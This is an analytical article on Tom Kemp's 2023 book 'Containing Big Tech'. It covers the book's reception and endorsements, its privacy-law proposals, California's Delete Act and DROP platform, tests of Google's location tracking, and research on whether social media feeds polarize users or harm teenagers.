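# Tom Kemp's "Containing Big Tech" (2023): its arguments, proposals and reception

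## The book, its author and its reception

*Containing Big Tech: How to Protect Our Civil Rights, Economy, and Democracy* is a 2023 book in which the Silicon Valley entrepreneur Tom Kemp argues that five American technology companies collect too much personal data, use artificial intelligence (AI) to exploit it and hold too much power over their markets. The five are Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Kemp calls them Big Tech and treats TikTok, the video app of the Chinese company ByteDance, as a likely sixth. Fast Company Press published the book on 22 August 2023 as a $27.95 hardback of 264 pages, according to the publisher's page, Greenleaf Book Group's *Containing Big Tech* (2023), and the listing for advance readers, NetGalley's *Containing Big Tech* (2023).

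### Kemp and the publisher

Kemp made his career in computer security. He ran Centrify, which sold security services to more than two thousand businesses and was renamed Delinea in 2022. Greenleaf Book Group calls him Centrify's founder, while the California Privacy Protection Agency (2025), in a notice about a later appointment, calls him a co-founder. He has also invested his own money in over a dozen start-ups as an angel investor. These investments give him inside knowledge of the industry, but also a financial interest in one of the book's conclusions, since an investor in start-ups gains when the largest companies leave them more room.

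In 2020 Kemp volunteered full-time on the campaign for California's Proposition 24, according to *Tom Kemp*, a profile by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He led the campaign's marketing. Voters passed the measure as the California Privacy Rights Act (CPRA), which strengthened the state's privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. Kemp then worked on bills, including one to tighten California's register of data brokers. It died in committee in May 2022, and Kemp blamed tech firms for quietly killing it. The next was the Delete Act, Senate Bill 362 of 2023, which lets residents tell all registered data brokers to delete their data with one request. Kemp says he proposed and co-drafted the bill in *Updates and Annotations* (2023), a running supplement to the book on his website. The legislature was still considering the bill when the book went on sale.

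In April 2025, Kemp became executive director of the California Privacy Protection Agency (CalPrivacy), which the CPRA had created. On 24 November 2026, with the state's one-request deletion platform running, he announced that he would leave in January for a new job, which he did not name (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*).

The publisher's business model affects how much weight its backing deserves. Greenleaf Book Group runs Fast Company Press as the exclusive book imprint of the business magazine Fast Company, according to a brochure by Fast Company Press (2025). Greenleaf is a hybrid publisher. A traditional publisher normally pays for production and gives the author a modest royalty. Most hybrids charge authors up front but leave them creative control, the rights and most of the royalties, according to Greenleaf Book Group's *About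 Greenleaf*. Greenleaf Book Group's *How Much Does It Cost to Work With a Hybrid Publisher?* explains that its authors pay toward editing, design, marketing and distribution under a plan priced case by case. The partner magazine takes a share of the royalties, and in exchange Greenleaf Book Group promises authors advertising support worth tens of thousands of dollars.

Fast Company Press says it is selective. It also markets itself to business leaders, in *Publish with Us*, by calling a book "the holy grail of marketing assets". These general terms do not show whether Kemp paid to publish or how much. But acceptance by such an imprint is weaker evidence of outside judgement than a contract from a publisher that risks only its own money.

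### Structure and thesis

The terms "surveillance advertising" and "data broker" recur throughout the book. Surveillance advertising, also called behavioural advertising, targets people using profiles of their tracked behaviour, such as the pages they visit and the places they go. A data broker is a company that collects and sells personal data about people with whom it has no direct relationship.

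*Containing Big Tech* has eight chapters, which Kemp sorts into three groups in the website synopsis. Chapters 1 to 3 are about data collection. The first describes the business model based on digital surveillance and discusses what it means for Americans now that the Supreme Court has overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion nationally. The second covers data brokers, and the third covers the data breaches and identity theft that become more likely as more data is stored.

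In chapters 4 to 7, Kemp turns to how the companies' AI systems use the data. He explains what AI is, why the companies are betting on it and how it becomes biased, then discusses persuasive technology, meaning design intended to change users' behaviour, and the screen addiction he attributes to it. The last two of these chapters cover children's safety online, then extremism and disinformation. In chapter 8, on competition, he argues that the companies' dominance has hurt entrepreneurs, innovation and the press.

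Every chapter ends with a road map of recommendations. Of the two appendices, one gives step-by-step instructions for protecting one's privacy online, and the other lists ingredients for a comprehensive federal privacy law, which the United States lacked in 2023. To keep the book short, Kemp moved sections on the types of data broker and on AI ethics to blog posts, along with much of the detail on Europe's AI Act. The online annotations, arranged by page number and mostly dated July 2023, contain updates and at least one correction, to page 17, which dates Google's revenue of $19 million to 2020 instead of 2000.

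The order of the chapters follows Kemp's argument that the eight topics are interlocking. The data that the companies gather feeds their AI, the AI creates further dangers when it acts on the data, and the companies' market positions worsen the damage to privacy, attention and public debate. A note that Kemp added about Threads, Meta's rival to Twitter, illustrates these links. Meta built the app on Instagram's existing network in July 2023, which helped it sign up over 100 million people within five days. Those users gave Meta more data, and it earns its money from profiling users for advertisers. The app's disclosures stated that it may collect health and financial data, precise location and search history. Meta held the app back from the European Union and partly blamed an EU competition law that limits the reuse of personal data across a company's products.

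If the threats do reinforce one another in this way, a privacy law alone would leave the companies' market power in place, and an antitrust case alone would let them keep the data. That would justify covering all three threats in one short book. But the claim is causal, and one apt example does not establish it for five companies with different businesses. Meta depends on advertising, for instance, while Apple mostly sells devices.

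Kemp calls his remedy containment. He describes technology as "a gift and a curse" and grants that the five companies have built products that improve many parts of life. He wants to keep those products and curb the companies' excesses. The cover shows an octopus-like creature, after old cartoons of the railway and oil monopolies, and Kemp considered putting "octopus" in the title. Still, his aim is milder than Cory Doctorow's in *The Internet Con*, which came out two weeks later. Kirkus Reviews' *The Internet Con* (2023) quotes Doctorow as saying that his book is for people who want to destroy Big Tech, because "there's no fixing Big Tech".

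### Reviews

Searches turned up one full review in the press. SiliconANGLE's *Book review* (2023), published on the technology news site the day before the book came out, is favorable. The reviewer recommends the book because it is several books in one, while conceding that this would not normally be a recommendation. The reviewer describes it as a reference work for consumers on what the companies know about them and how to take back control, a manual for managers of business computing on complying with privacy rules and preventing leaks of sensitive data, and a to-do list for legislators. The review is aimed mainly at the managers. The reviewer urges them to get a copy at once and expects even firms that have already taken some of the steps in the privacy appendix to learn something.

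The reviewer especially liked Kemp's mixture of business experience and practical testing. Google had claimed to have cleaned up its location tracking, so Kemp tested this by posing as someone seeking an abortion. He set up appointments at local clinics, visited drug stores and shopped online, and found that Google logged his activity and location about every six minutes. The reviewer also singled out the reach of Meta's tracking pixel, code that reports visitors' actions to Meta from a third of the most popular websites, and Kemp's account of how the companies pursued engagement at the expense of children.

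The reviewer and Kemp are equally gloomy about politics. The reviewer describes the American part of the book as a sad tale of laws that never pass, and the European part as a sad tale of laws that regulators enforce lightly. Kemp told the reviewer that nobody would change Section 230, the law that shields platforms from lawsuits over what their users post, and that he didn't expect a federal privacy law either. He expected pressure to come from EU rules due in 2024. He also dismissed recent research that Meta had partly funded, saying the company had set the agenda and supplied the data.

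This is good evidence that a specialist journalist found the book clear and useful. The reviewer does not ask whether the proposals would work or what they would cost, and quotes only Kemp.

Opinions on NetGalley, a site where publishers give away advance copies in the hope of reviews, are more numerous and more mixed. Most readers in NetGalley's *Member Reviews* praise the research, the plain explanations and the concrete steps, and one thought the solutions the most realistic of any book they had read on the subject. The most common complaint, made by three reviewers, is that people who follow technology news will already know much of the material. Two of the three were otherwise enthusiastic. The third also found the book repetitive, could not decide whether the writing or the topic was to blame, and would probably have given up on it had it not come from NetGalley. This reviewer wanted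 a much longer privacy appendix, though another loved the appendix as it was. Listeners in a separate set of *Member Reviews* for the audiobook were mostly content, but one found the audiobook a little dry and did not like the narrator.

One substantive objection came from a reader who called the book a good introduction but wanted examples from the Global South and more on how the technology of rich countries exploits people in developing ones. The same words appear with a rating of three on the *Containing Big Tech* (2023) page of Hardcover, a site where readers log their books, so both comments are probably from the same reader. The objection is fair, since the book compares American law mainly with European law.

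Another NetGalley review repeats SiliconANGLE's nearly word for word, including the description of the book as several books in one volume, so it doesn't count as a second opinion. The other advance readers mostly agree that the book works as a survey for newcomers but tells specialists little that is new. They had free copies and chose to write reviews, so their opinions are little evidence of how a typical buyer would react.

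Searches found no reviews in Kirkus Reviews, Publishers Weekly, Library Journal, Booklist or Foreword, trade publications that librarians and booksellers consult. The book's listing on BookLife, a site for independent authors, reprints the publisher's description and has no review. A broader search for reviews in newspapers and scholarly journals, and for hostile reviews anywhere, also found none. Few critics of any kind seem to have reviewed the book, so the lack of hostile reviews is poor evidence that its argument is sound.

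### Awards and sales claims

The book's best-documented distinction came from Porchlight, a bookseller that serves companies. Porchlight's *The 2023 Business Book Awards* (2023) lists forty books, five in each of eight categories, with Kemp's under Current Events & Public Affairs. Entry was free, and Porchlight (2023) had announced beforehand that it would not name category or overall winners that year. Kemp (2023), in *"Containing Big Tech" Wins 2023 Porchlight Business Book Award*, called the book a winner and one of six in its category. It is fair to call any of the forty books a winner, but the category had only five.

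The citation is the closest thing to a second independent review. In *The 2023 Porchlight Business Book Awards*, Schleicher (2023) pairs Kemp with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind and author of *The Coming Wave*, as insiders who argue for containment. Schleicher values Kemp for having helped write legislation, though much of the passage is about Schleicher's own alarm over surveillance and democracy. Porchlight also had other ties to the book. The publisher's marketing plan on NetGalley named Porchlight as a channel for reaching booksellers and librarians, and Porchlight published an excerpt on children's safety. Neither fact suggests that anyone bought the award.

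The other distinctions rest on Kemp's announcements, among them Kemp (2023), in *Audiobook of "Containing Big Tech" Makes Amazon's Hot New Release List*.

| Distinction | Category | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon "#1 New Release" | Computer & Internet Law | Nearly three months before publication | Kemp |
| Gold medal, Nonfiction Authors Association | Nonfiction Book Awards | 2023, before publication | Kemp |
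| Amazon bestseller, hardback and e-book | Privacy & Surveillance | Third month on sale | Kemp |
| Amazon top ten, audiobook | Science & Technology Public Policy | November 2023 | Kemp |
| Finalist, National Indie Excellence Awards | Technology | 2024 | Kemp |
| Amazon bestseller | Privacy & Surveillance | Over a year after publication | Kemp |

Kemp also reported that the book was an Amazon bestseller and "#1 new release" on publication day. An Amazon category rank shows only how a book sold relative to others in the same narrow category, and Kemp's announcements give no sales figures.

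The book's appearances on reading lists also need careful interpretation. Kemp (2023) quotes three lists in *"Containing Big Tech" Named to Various 2023 Reading Lists*. TechEquity Collaborative, a civil society group concerned with the tech industry's economic effects, recommended the book as one of five and summarised it in its own words. The Next Big Idea Club, which had already named it a "must-read" for August 2023, featured it among nine new books. However, the praise Kemp quotes from the club is a lightly trimmed version of the closing paragraph of the publisher's description. The third list came from Steve Tout, a podcast host who had also written an endorsement for the book and produced its launch event.

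### The policy audience

The book's most prominent supporters work in politics and advocacy. Ro Khanna, a member of Congress, praised its "clear and comprehensive vision" for making the tech sector accountable. Beeban Kidron, a British baroness who chairs the children's digital rights group 5Rights Foundation, applauded Kemp's view that privacy is child safety. Marc Rotenberg, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, thought the book prescient because it came out just as AI threatened to worsen the industry's excesses. Alastair Mactaggart, co-author of the CPRA, and Lydia de la Torre, then on the board of CalPrivacy, also recommended it.

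These are endorsements, which the publisher labelled "Advance Praise". Authors and publishers solicit endorsements before publication to help sell a book, and they print only the favourable ones. Kemp thanks Kidron in the annotations for the quotation on the back cover, and thanks another endorser, the media policy scholar Stuart Brotman, in similar terms. Some of the endorsers were allies. Mactaggart recalls in his endorsement that Kemp was "on the front lines with me" in 2020, and Rick Arney, another of the CPRA's authors, also contributed praise.

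Kemp is an angel investor in Holistic AI, whose chief executive, Adriano Koshiyama, also endorsed the book, calling it a brilliant look at where the big vendors are taking AI. Kemp discloses the investment in an annotation to page 78, where he links to one of the company's blog posts, but he does not mention it on the website page that carries Koshiyama's praise. The endorsements from Khanna and Kidron show that the book's themes appealed to people who make or shape law. Praise from a campaign partner or from a company in which the author has a stake carries much less weight, though these connections do not make it insincere.

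Podcasts reached a similar audience. The publisher planned a targeted podcast campaign, and four of the endorsers host shows on privacy or digital identity: Tout, Jeff Jockisch, Debra Farber and Debbie Reynolds. Outside that group, Andrew Keen interviewed Kemp about the political and economic dangers of the big tech companies for *Keen On*, a series that Lit Hub carries.

There is much less evidence that legislators used the book. The California and Texas senates both gave Kemp commendations, which he announced in March 2024, but these honoured his work on privacy policy in the two states. No known bill or hearing cites the book. But when Kemp took over CalPrivacy in 2025, the agency listed the book among his qualifications, and the trade news service MLex, in *Policy advisor Kemp appointed to lead California privacy agency*, introduced him as an adviser who had written a book criticising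 Big Tech. The Delete Act became law on 10 October 2023, seven weeks after publication, but Kemp had proposed and helped to draft the bill before the book appeared, so the timing is not evidence that the book won it votes.

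## Surveillance advertising, data brokers and privacy law

### How data becomes harmful

In a summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, Kemp compares internet users to petrol cars. As people use websites, apps and connected devices, they give off "data exhaust", a trail of their searches, purchases and locations. Companies such as Google and Meta collect this data and use it for surveillance advertising. But the same records can be put to worse uses, or "weaponized" in Kemp's word, if they reach a prosecutor in a state that bans abortion, a hostile government or a thief.

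The companies also collect data far beyond their own sites, through tools such as the Meta Pixel. In the annotations, Kemp cites a June 2023 investigation by The Markup, which found that twelve of the largest American drugstore chains were passing sensitive health information to Facebook. The data included shopping-cart items such as HIV tests, pregnancy tests and emergency contraception, along with cookies and IP addresses that could identify the shopper. A congressional report the next month confirmed that tax preparation companies had shared private taxpayer data with Meta and Google. ProPublica's *Websites selling abortion pills share sensitive data with Google* describes nine such sites that sent Google a number unique to each visitor's browser. This collection through other sites is the best-documented step in Kemp's argument, because investigators can observe what a web page transmits.

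America's health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals and certain other health organisations but not every business that handles health data. In "Containing Big Tech, Federal Privacy Law, & Investing in Privacy Tech", an episode of *The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast* recorded in June 2023, Kemp pointed out that a start-up with a health app could sell the data it collected as long as it disclosed this in its privacy notice.

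Data brokers combine government records, commercial data and online tracking, and sort people into groups for sale. In 2023, researchers found a spreadsheet listing 650,000 such groups on the website of Xandr, an advertising platform owned by Microsoft. Some labels described people as prone to depression or as heavy buyers of pregnancy tests. Kemp also notes a Wall Street Journal report that an anti-abortion group in Wisconsin had used phone data to target advertisements at visitors to Planned Parenthood, which provides abortions.

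Governments can buy the data or demand it from the companies that hold it. An internal report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, released in June 2023, revealed that federal agencies had bought "vast amounts" of Americans' personal information from brokers. The agencies regard data on open sale as publicly available, so they do not seek a warrant. Police can also use a geofence warrant to require a company to hand over records of the devices that were in a particular area during a particular period.

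The Supreme Court has since limited such demands. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided in June 2026, a 6–3 majority held that police conduct a search under the Fourth Amendment when they use a geofence warrant to obtain location history, according to Scientific American's *The Supreme Court just limited police access to your phone's location trail*. The Court sent the case back to the appeals court to decide whether the warrant, which followed a credit union robbery, was reasonable, as Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS holds that cell phone user has reasonable expectation of privacy* (2026) explains. The case was about data police demanded from Google, not data an agency bought from a broker, so it did not settle the problem with purchases that Kemp wanted Congress to fix.

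Kemp's abortion examples are mostly about what prosecutors could do. He warns that investigators could subpoena the searches and map directions of an Idaho resident who helps a minor get an abortion in Washington State. He also quotes Mississippi's attorney general, who told the Biden administration in 2023 that the state needed information about residents who had abortions elsewhere. The quotation is good evidence that officials are interested in such data, but it does not show how often anyone has used commercial data in a prosecution.

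### The Google location test

In July 2022, a week after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, Google promised to delete records of visits to abortion clinics and other sensitive places soon after the visits occurred. The promise covered only Location History, which is off by default, and would not take effect until "the coming weeks", according to Fortune's *Google to delete user data on trips to abortion clinics* (2022). Google did not commit to deleting search histories automatically, as Axios noted in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Protecting people's privacy on health topics*.

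Kemp carried out his test that August, posing as someone seeking an abortion. He found that Google was not deleting location data on abortion clinic visits as it had said it would. He told SiliconANGLE that Google had also logged the ads it showed him, the pages he visited and the notifications on his Android phone. The log had an entry about every six minutes, which did not itself break the promise, since Google had never offered to stop recording.

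One person with one phone can disprove a claim that Google always deletes such records, but he cannot show how often it fails to, or why. Google may not have finished introducing the change by August. Some entries may also have survived because users had confirmed them. Google later updated *Protecting people's privacy on health topics* (2022) to say it would stop prompting people to confirm sensitive visits, to prevent "the inadvertent creation of persistent entries".

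Others soon ran similar tests. *Google's data collection and policies could endanger those seeking abortions*, by the campaign group Accountable Tech, describes how a staff member set up an unused Android phone and a new Google account on 17 August 2022 for a trip from Cleveland to a Planned Parenthood clinic in Pittsburgh. The Guardian's Johana Bhuiyan contacted Kemp that November and later published his findings alongside the group's, bringing the existing tests to a wider public.

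In May 2023 Geoffrey Fowler reported in the Washington Post that Google had logged his visit to an abortion clinic. For the newspaper's own test, reporters went to clinics in California and Florida and found that Google did not delete the location data "in any consistent way", according to IAPP's *Google found to inconsistently delete user abortion clinic location data*. Google also kept abortion-related searches. By then ten months had passed since Google's promise, so a slow rollout was no longer a convincing excuse. Ten senators wrote to Google's chief executive.

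*Google's Location Data Policy Update* (Geoghegan, 2024), published by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, reports that Google kept data revealing clinic visits in about half of Accountable Tech's later experiments. This fits the Post's finding of inconsistency, though a campaign group's experiments cannot establish the rate for all users. EPIC and Accountable Tech complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, in January 2024.

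Google had announced a more thorough change the month before. It would keep Location History on users' phones and, by default, delete it after three months instead of eighteen. Geoghegan thought this could defeat many geofence warrants, because Google cannot hand over data it does not have. But police could still ask for search records or get less precise locations from phone networks.

### Identity theft

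Kemp's statistics on identity theft are weaker support for the book's argument. He cites FTC figures showing that reported cases rose from 650,000 in 2019 to over 1.4 million in 2021, and attributes the increase to the over-collection of personal data. But the pandemic began between those years, and criminals used stolen identities to claim the expanded unemployment benefits. That fraud could have raised the total sharply even if companies had collected no more data than before. The totals do not separate this fraud from other identity theft, so they cannot measure the effect of over-collection.

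The figures are even weaker evidence of the five companies' responsibility. To impersonate someone, a thief usually needs identity documents, account numbers or passwords, and many organisations besides Big Tech hold those. Kemp's argument that less data can leak if companies and brokers store less is sounder than his statistic, because it would be true even if benefit fraud explained the whole rise.

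### Kemp's ingredients for a federal law

On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, host Debra Farber asked Kemp about the book's "ingredients" for a federal privacy law. He said consumers should have the right to know what data companies collect about them, correct it, refuse its sale and reject automated decisions. Businesses would have to collect only the data they need (data minimisation), keep it secure, answer consumers' requests and not use it to discriminate. Larger organisations would also have to appoint data protection officers, as many in Europe must, and assess the risks of highly sensitive uses of data.

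Following European law, Kemp would ban surveillance advertising only when it uses sensitive data or targets children. Otherwise, he relies mainly on making it easy to opt out. People would set an opt-out signal, such as the existing Global Privacy Control, once in their browser or phone, and every business would have to treat it as an instruction not to sell or share their data. For data brokers, he wanted a national version of the Delete Act's single deletion request. In Serious Privacy's *Big tech in a small world (with Tom Kemp)*, a podcast from the same summer, he offered these two measures as his main suggestions for policymakers.

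A central agency, possibly part of the FTC, would enforce the law. Kemp would let individuals sue only in limited cases, such as the theft of their data, as a compromise between Democrats who want a right to sue and Republicans who oppose it. He would also let states pass stronger laws.

Kemp had a financial interest in such laws. He had invested in PrivacyCode, Secuvy and Privaini, start-ups that sell privacy tools to businesses, and he told Farber that laws, regulations and consumer awareness were driving the market. Farber disclosed that she had invested in PrivacyCode and advised the other two. These ties are a reason to seek evidence from people with nothing to gain, though they do not make the proposals wrong.

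In *Let's Make Privacy Easy*, published the day before the book, Kemp (2023) gave some evidence for his emphasis on convenience. Only 5,000 Californians asked Meta to delete their data in 2022, although state law gave them the right. In contrast, he wrote, 96% of Apple users blocked tracking by other companies when Apple made it simple. Kemp concluded that people want privacy but find their rights too hard to use. The low number of requests could also mean that most people care little about what data Meta holds. Apple's figure is evidence against this, although its users did not have to pay or give up a free service to block tracking.

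Kemp also explained why American privacy laws rely on people opting out. California's legislators feared that requiring consent in advance would violate the First Amendment under the Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Sorrell v. IMS Health*. Europe does require consent, but Kemp conceded that its cookie banners had worn people out. He therefore wanted to require opt-out signals and ban dark patterns, which are designs that steer or obstruct users' choices.

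### The case for targeted advertising

Many who favour a federal law reject this approach. In *How to Improve the American Privacy Rights Act*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, Johnson (2024) urged Congress to remove data minimisation from a bill it was considering and give consumers more control instead. Johnson also opposed a universal opt-out, called "dark patterns" a subjective buzzword, and argued that Congress should prohibit objectively harmful practices.

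The economic argument against strict limits is strongest for small businesses. A shop selling equipment for a rare hobby cannot afford to advertise to everyone, and tracking helps it find the few people likely to buy. Targeting also makes advertising space more valuable, which helps pay for free websites and apps. If millions of people opt out with one setting, some of that value disappears. Large platforms can still learn a lot from their own users, but small sellers and publishers depend more on outside data. Badly designed privacy rules could therefore strengthen the companies that Kemp wants to contain. This objection is serious, but its importance depends on how much revenue small firms would lose, which cannot be known from reasoning alone.

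The objection has less force against Kemp's proposals than against a ban on all targeting. A small shop could still reach adults who had not opted out, provided it did not use sensitive data. It could also advertise on pages related to what it sells without knowing who was reading them. When Norway temporarily banned Meta's behavioural advertising in 2023, the company could still tailor advertisements to what users had written in the "about" section of their profiles.

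Privacy advocates doubt that consumer control is enough. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, told a House committee that any serious federal privacy law needs data minimisation, narrow permitted uses of data, universal opt-outs and protection from harms caused by AI. It accuses Big Tech's trade associations of consistently opposing strong privacy protections. The case for data minimisation is that it protects people who never look at their privacy settings. Unlike an opt-out, however, it also restricts data use for people who would happily trade their data for a better service.

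### The Delete Act and DROP

California has now tested one of Kemp's proposals, a single deletion request to all data brokers. The state already had a public register of brokers, but people had to contact about five hundred companies one by one. Kemp took the idea for the Delete Act to his state senator, Josh Becker, and compared it to the federal Do Not Call list, which lets people refuse telemarketing with one registration.

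The model was a federal bill, also called the DELETE Act, that senators from both parties had introduced in 2022. Sherman (2023), in *Data Broker Registries in Bills*, explains how it would have worked. A person would submit a name, address, email address and phone number through one free form. The FTC's system would hash these details, converting them into strings of letters and numbers. Brokers would hash their own records the same way and look for matches, so the government would not have to give them a readable list of people seeking privacy. Brokers would check for requests at least every 31 days and have another 31 days to delete the data. They would also keep a suppression list so that they did not collect it again.

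California's version passed the state Senate by 32 votes to 8 in May 2023. Planned Parenthood's California affiliates supported it, and Kemp publicised an online poll that put public support at 81%. Data brokers opposed it, and Politico obtained internal emails showing that they planned to use the consumer data they had collected to influence the legislation. This gave Kemp an example of the power he was trying to limit. The bill passed both houses by wide margins, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it that October.

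The resulting website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), opened in January 2026. Since August, brokers have faced penalties for ignoring requests. By late November, more than 600,000 people were using DROP. Smalley reports that Kemp put the average at more than 200 deletions per user. That comes to at least 120 million deletions.

These numbers support Kemp's view that convenience matters. Over a hundred times as many people used DROP in its first eleven months as asked Meta to delete their data in 2022. The comparison is loose, since people may be more willing to delete their data from a broker they have never heard of than from a service they use. Even so, about 98% of Californians had not used DROP, and deletion counts do not show whether identity theft or stalking has fallen.

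*The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction*, in the California Law Review, repeats a criticism that California's privacy law is "riddled with loopholes" for publicly available information. These loopholes matter to people hiding from an abuser, because data brokers get some of their data from government records.

Senate Bill 923, also by Becker and signed on 27 September 2026, closes a different gap. California's general privacy law allowed businesses to refuse customers' requests to delete information obtained from someone else. The new law ends that exception from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026). Businesses may keep a suppression list so that the data stays deleted when they buy new records. Those that operate only online must also offer a way to submit requests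 on their sites, such as a web form, instead of just an email address. The law does not change the Delete Act and applies to companies that people deal with directly, which DROP does not cover unless they are also data brokers.

CalPrivacy sponsored this bill while Kemp was its director. In November 2026 the agency announced its largest fine, close to $3 million, against Federal Express for violating the general privacy law. Smalley credits the agency under Kemp with the country's most comprehensive rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions.

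### Preemption and the missing federal law

Kemp predicted in 2023 that no new federal privacy law would pass. He was right about the comprehensive law that the book calls for, which Congress had still not passed by late November 2026. But the prediction was wrong as stated, because in 2024 Congress barred data brokers from supplying Americans' sensitive data to foreign adversaries, which addresses one of the dangers he described.

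Kemp considers the largest obstacle to be preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which by many estimates came closer to passing than any other comprehensive bill, would have preempted most state privacy laws. An expert interviewed by The Markup thought it was better than California's law, partly because it protected people from discriminatory uses of data and gave them a broader right to sue. California's privacy agency disagreed, arguing that the state's rules on data minimisation, dark patterns, opt-outs and automated decisions were stronger, and that the state's constitution protected them from being weakened.

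Kemp made similar criticisms of the next major attempt, the American Privacy Rights Act. In posts from April and May, Kemp (2024) argued that it fell far short of California's regulation of data brokers and called the second draft "a big gift to the industry". He compared the bill to waterfall software development, in which a team sets the plan at the start, and California's approach to agile development, in which the team keeps revising it. He had warned on Serious Privacy that Congress might take 30 or 40 years to update a privacy law, so states needed the freedom to respond to new technology. He wanted federal law to set minimum protections that states could strengthen.

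There is also a strong case for a national law weaker than California's. Different state laws make compliance harder, and Kemp himself described the fifty state laws on data breaches as "a complete patchwork". In 2023 he estimated that the twelve states with privacy laws, or about to have them, held only a quarter of the US population. Passing a weaker national law instead of waiting for one that satisfied California could have helped many of the rest, though it would have taken rights away from Californians.

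Kemp has proposed compromises on federal preemption of state privacy laws, including in a post of 6 May 2024. On The Shifting Privacy Left Podcast, he suggested delaying preemption for a few years or exempting California, though he admitted he had not fully thought the idea through. As head of CalPrivacy, however, he lobbied against federal preemption of California's privacy laws. By then he had more to defend, since a federal law that capped state protections could have overridden both the CPRA and the Delete Act.

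## AI, addictive design and children's online safety

### What the book means by AI

Kemp uses "AI" broadly. In an annotation to page 78, he quotes the definition in the EU's draft AI Act, which covers machines that generate "predictions, recommendations, or decisions". The book is mainly about software that recommends content to people or helps make decisions about them. His summary for the Next Big Idea Club mentions Apple's Siri and Amazon's Alexa but not ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released in November 2022.

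Kemp warns that AI can be biased against some groups. For example, a hiring system trained on a company's past choices can learn the prejudice in them. He followed a California bill that would have required developers of AI for jobs, housing and education to assess its impact, notify people and let them opt out. The bill died in 2023 after strong objections from the tech industry.

Kemp's chapter on persuasive technology also covers dark patterns. In June 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of using them to trick millions of people into Prime subscriptions and then make it hard to cancel. Amazon settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025. The case is good evidence that a Big Tech company used manipulative design, though it concerned sign-up and cancellation pages, not AI.

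Social media feeds combine AI and persuasion. Software predicts which posts each user will watch, click on or answer, and puts those at the top. The longer people stay, the more advertisements the company can sell and the more behaviour it can record to improve its predictions. If a frightening or outrageous post holds attention, a system built to maximize engagement will show it to more people, even if nobody intends harm. Kemp cites critics who claim that Meta's systems favour controversy, disinformation and extremism in this way, and that users have become "measurably more polarized".

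### Do feeds polarize people?

Four papers published in July 2023, a month before the book, tested that claim with data from the 2020 US election. Seventeen outside academics worked on them with researchers at Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) gave some consenting Facebook and Instagram users a feed with the newest posts first and compared them over three months with users who kept the normal algorithm. Another experiment removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut what users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third.

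None of these changes detectably affected polarization, either on issues or in feelings toward the other party. The newest-first feed contained more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources, but people with that feed spent much less time on both platforms. The experiments support Kemp's claim that algorithms hold attention, but not the critics' claim that algorithms divide people.

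The fourth paper analysed the political news available to 208 million American Facebook users. Conservatives and liberals saw largely separate news, and most stories that fact-checkers rated false circulated among conservatives. This does not show that Facebook caused the separation, because people also choose their friends and the pages they follow.

Kemp objected that Meta had helped to shape the research. He also told SiliconANGLE that the platforms were "talking out of both sides of their mouths", because they promise advertisers influence but deny having it when something bad happens. That argument is weak, since an advertisement can persuade people to buy a product without changing how they feel about a political party. His complaint about Meta's role is stronger. Wagner (2023), the project's independent observer, judged the work rigorous but titled his assessment *Independence by permission*,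 partly because Meta controlled access to the raw data. However, the outside academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over the papers' conclusions.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues, 2024) found that Facebook had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced the untrustworthy news in users' feeds by about a quarter. The "normal" algorithm in the experiment was therefore milder than usual, which could have hidden some of the harm.

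Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did not need the company's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts hostile to the other party up or down people's feeds. Over ten days, this changed people's feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale. In an experiment with nearly 5,000 users, Gauthier and colleagues (2026) found that switching on X's algorithm moved some political opinions to the right but did not increase hostility between parties.

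The posts a feed promotes can therefore change political attitudes slightly, but this does not show that engagement-based ranking explains America's long-term polarization. Short experiments are poorly suited to testing that explanation, because changing one person's feed for three months does not undo years of earlier use or change what that person's friends see.

### The TikTok test

The children's chapter, excerpted by Porchlight Books as *Falling Down Rabbit Holes*, opens with a Wall Street Journal experiment. In 2021 reporters set up a few dozen automated accounts posing as users aged 13 to 15 and programmed them to browse TikTok's For You feed. One account, registered to a 13-year-old, received 569 videos about drug use. Together the accounts received more than a hundred videos recommending pornography sites, and others that encouraged drinking and eating disorders.

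The test proves that TikTok's system would show such material to an account it had reason to treat as a child's, but not how many real children saw that much of it, because the results depend on how the reporters programmed the accounts to behave. In the annotations, Kemp adds a similar test from 2023, in which researchers found that YouTube recommended gun videos to accounts for children as young as nine.

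### Social media and young people's mental health

Kemp reports that depression rates among American teenagers doubled between 2009 and 2019, and that the suicide rate among people aged 10 to 24 rose by 57% between 2007 and 2018. He adds that emergency room visits involving eating disorders doubled among girls aged 12 to 17 between 2019 and 2022. He concedes that researchers attribute the decline in young people's mental health to "many factors", but argues that social media has made it worse.

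The trends alone cannot show how much worse social media has made teenagers' mental health. The suicide figures begin three years before Instagram existed, and the eating disorder figures span the pandemic. Kemp also cites internal Meta presentations on how Instagram could send struggling teenagers into a "downward spiral". The presentations show that Meta knew of a danger to some users, which matters for judging the company, but they do not measure how much it contributed to the national trend.

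When the book came out, psychologist Mary Alvord said in Scientific American's *Here's How to Actually Keep Kids and Teens Safe Online* that researchers could point to correlations but not yet to "cause and effect". That December, a committee of the US National Academies similarly concluded that the evidence did not show that social media had changed adolescents' health across the population.

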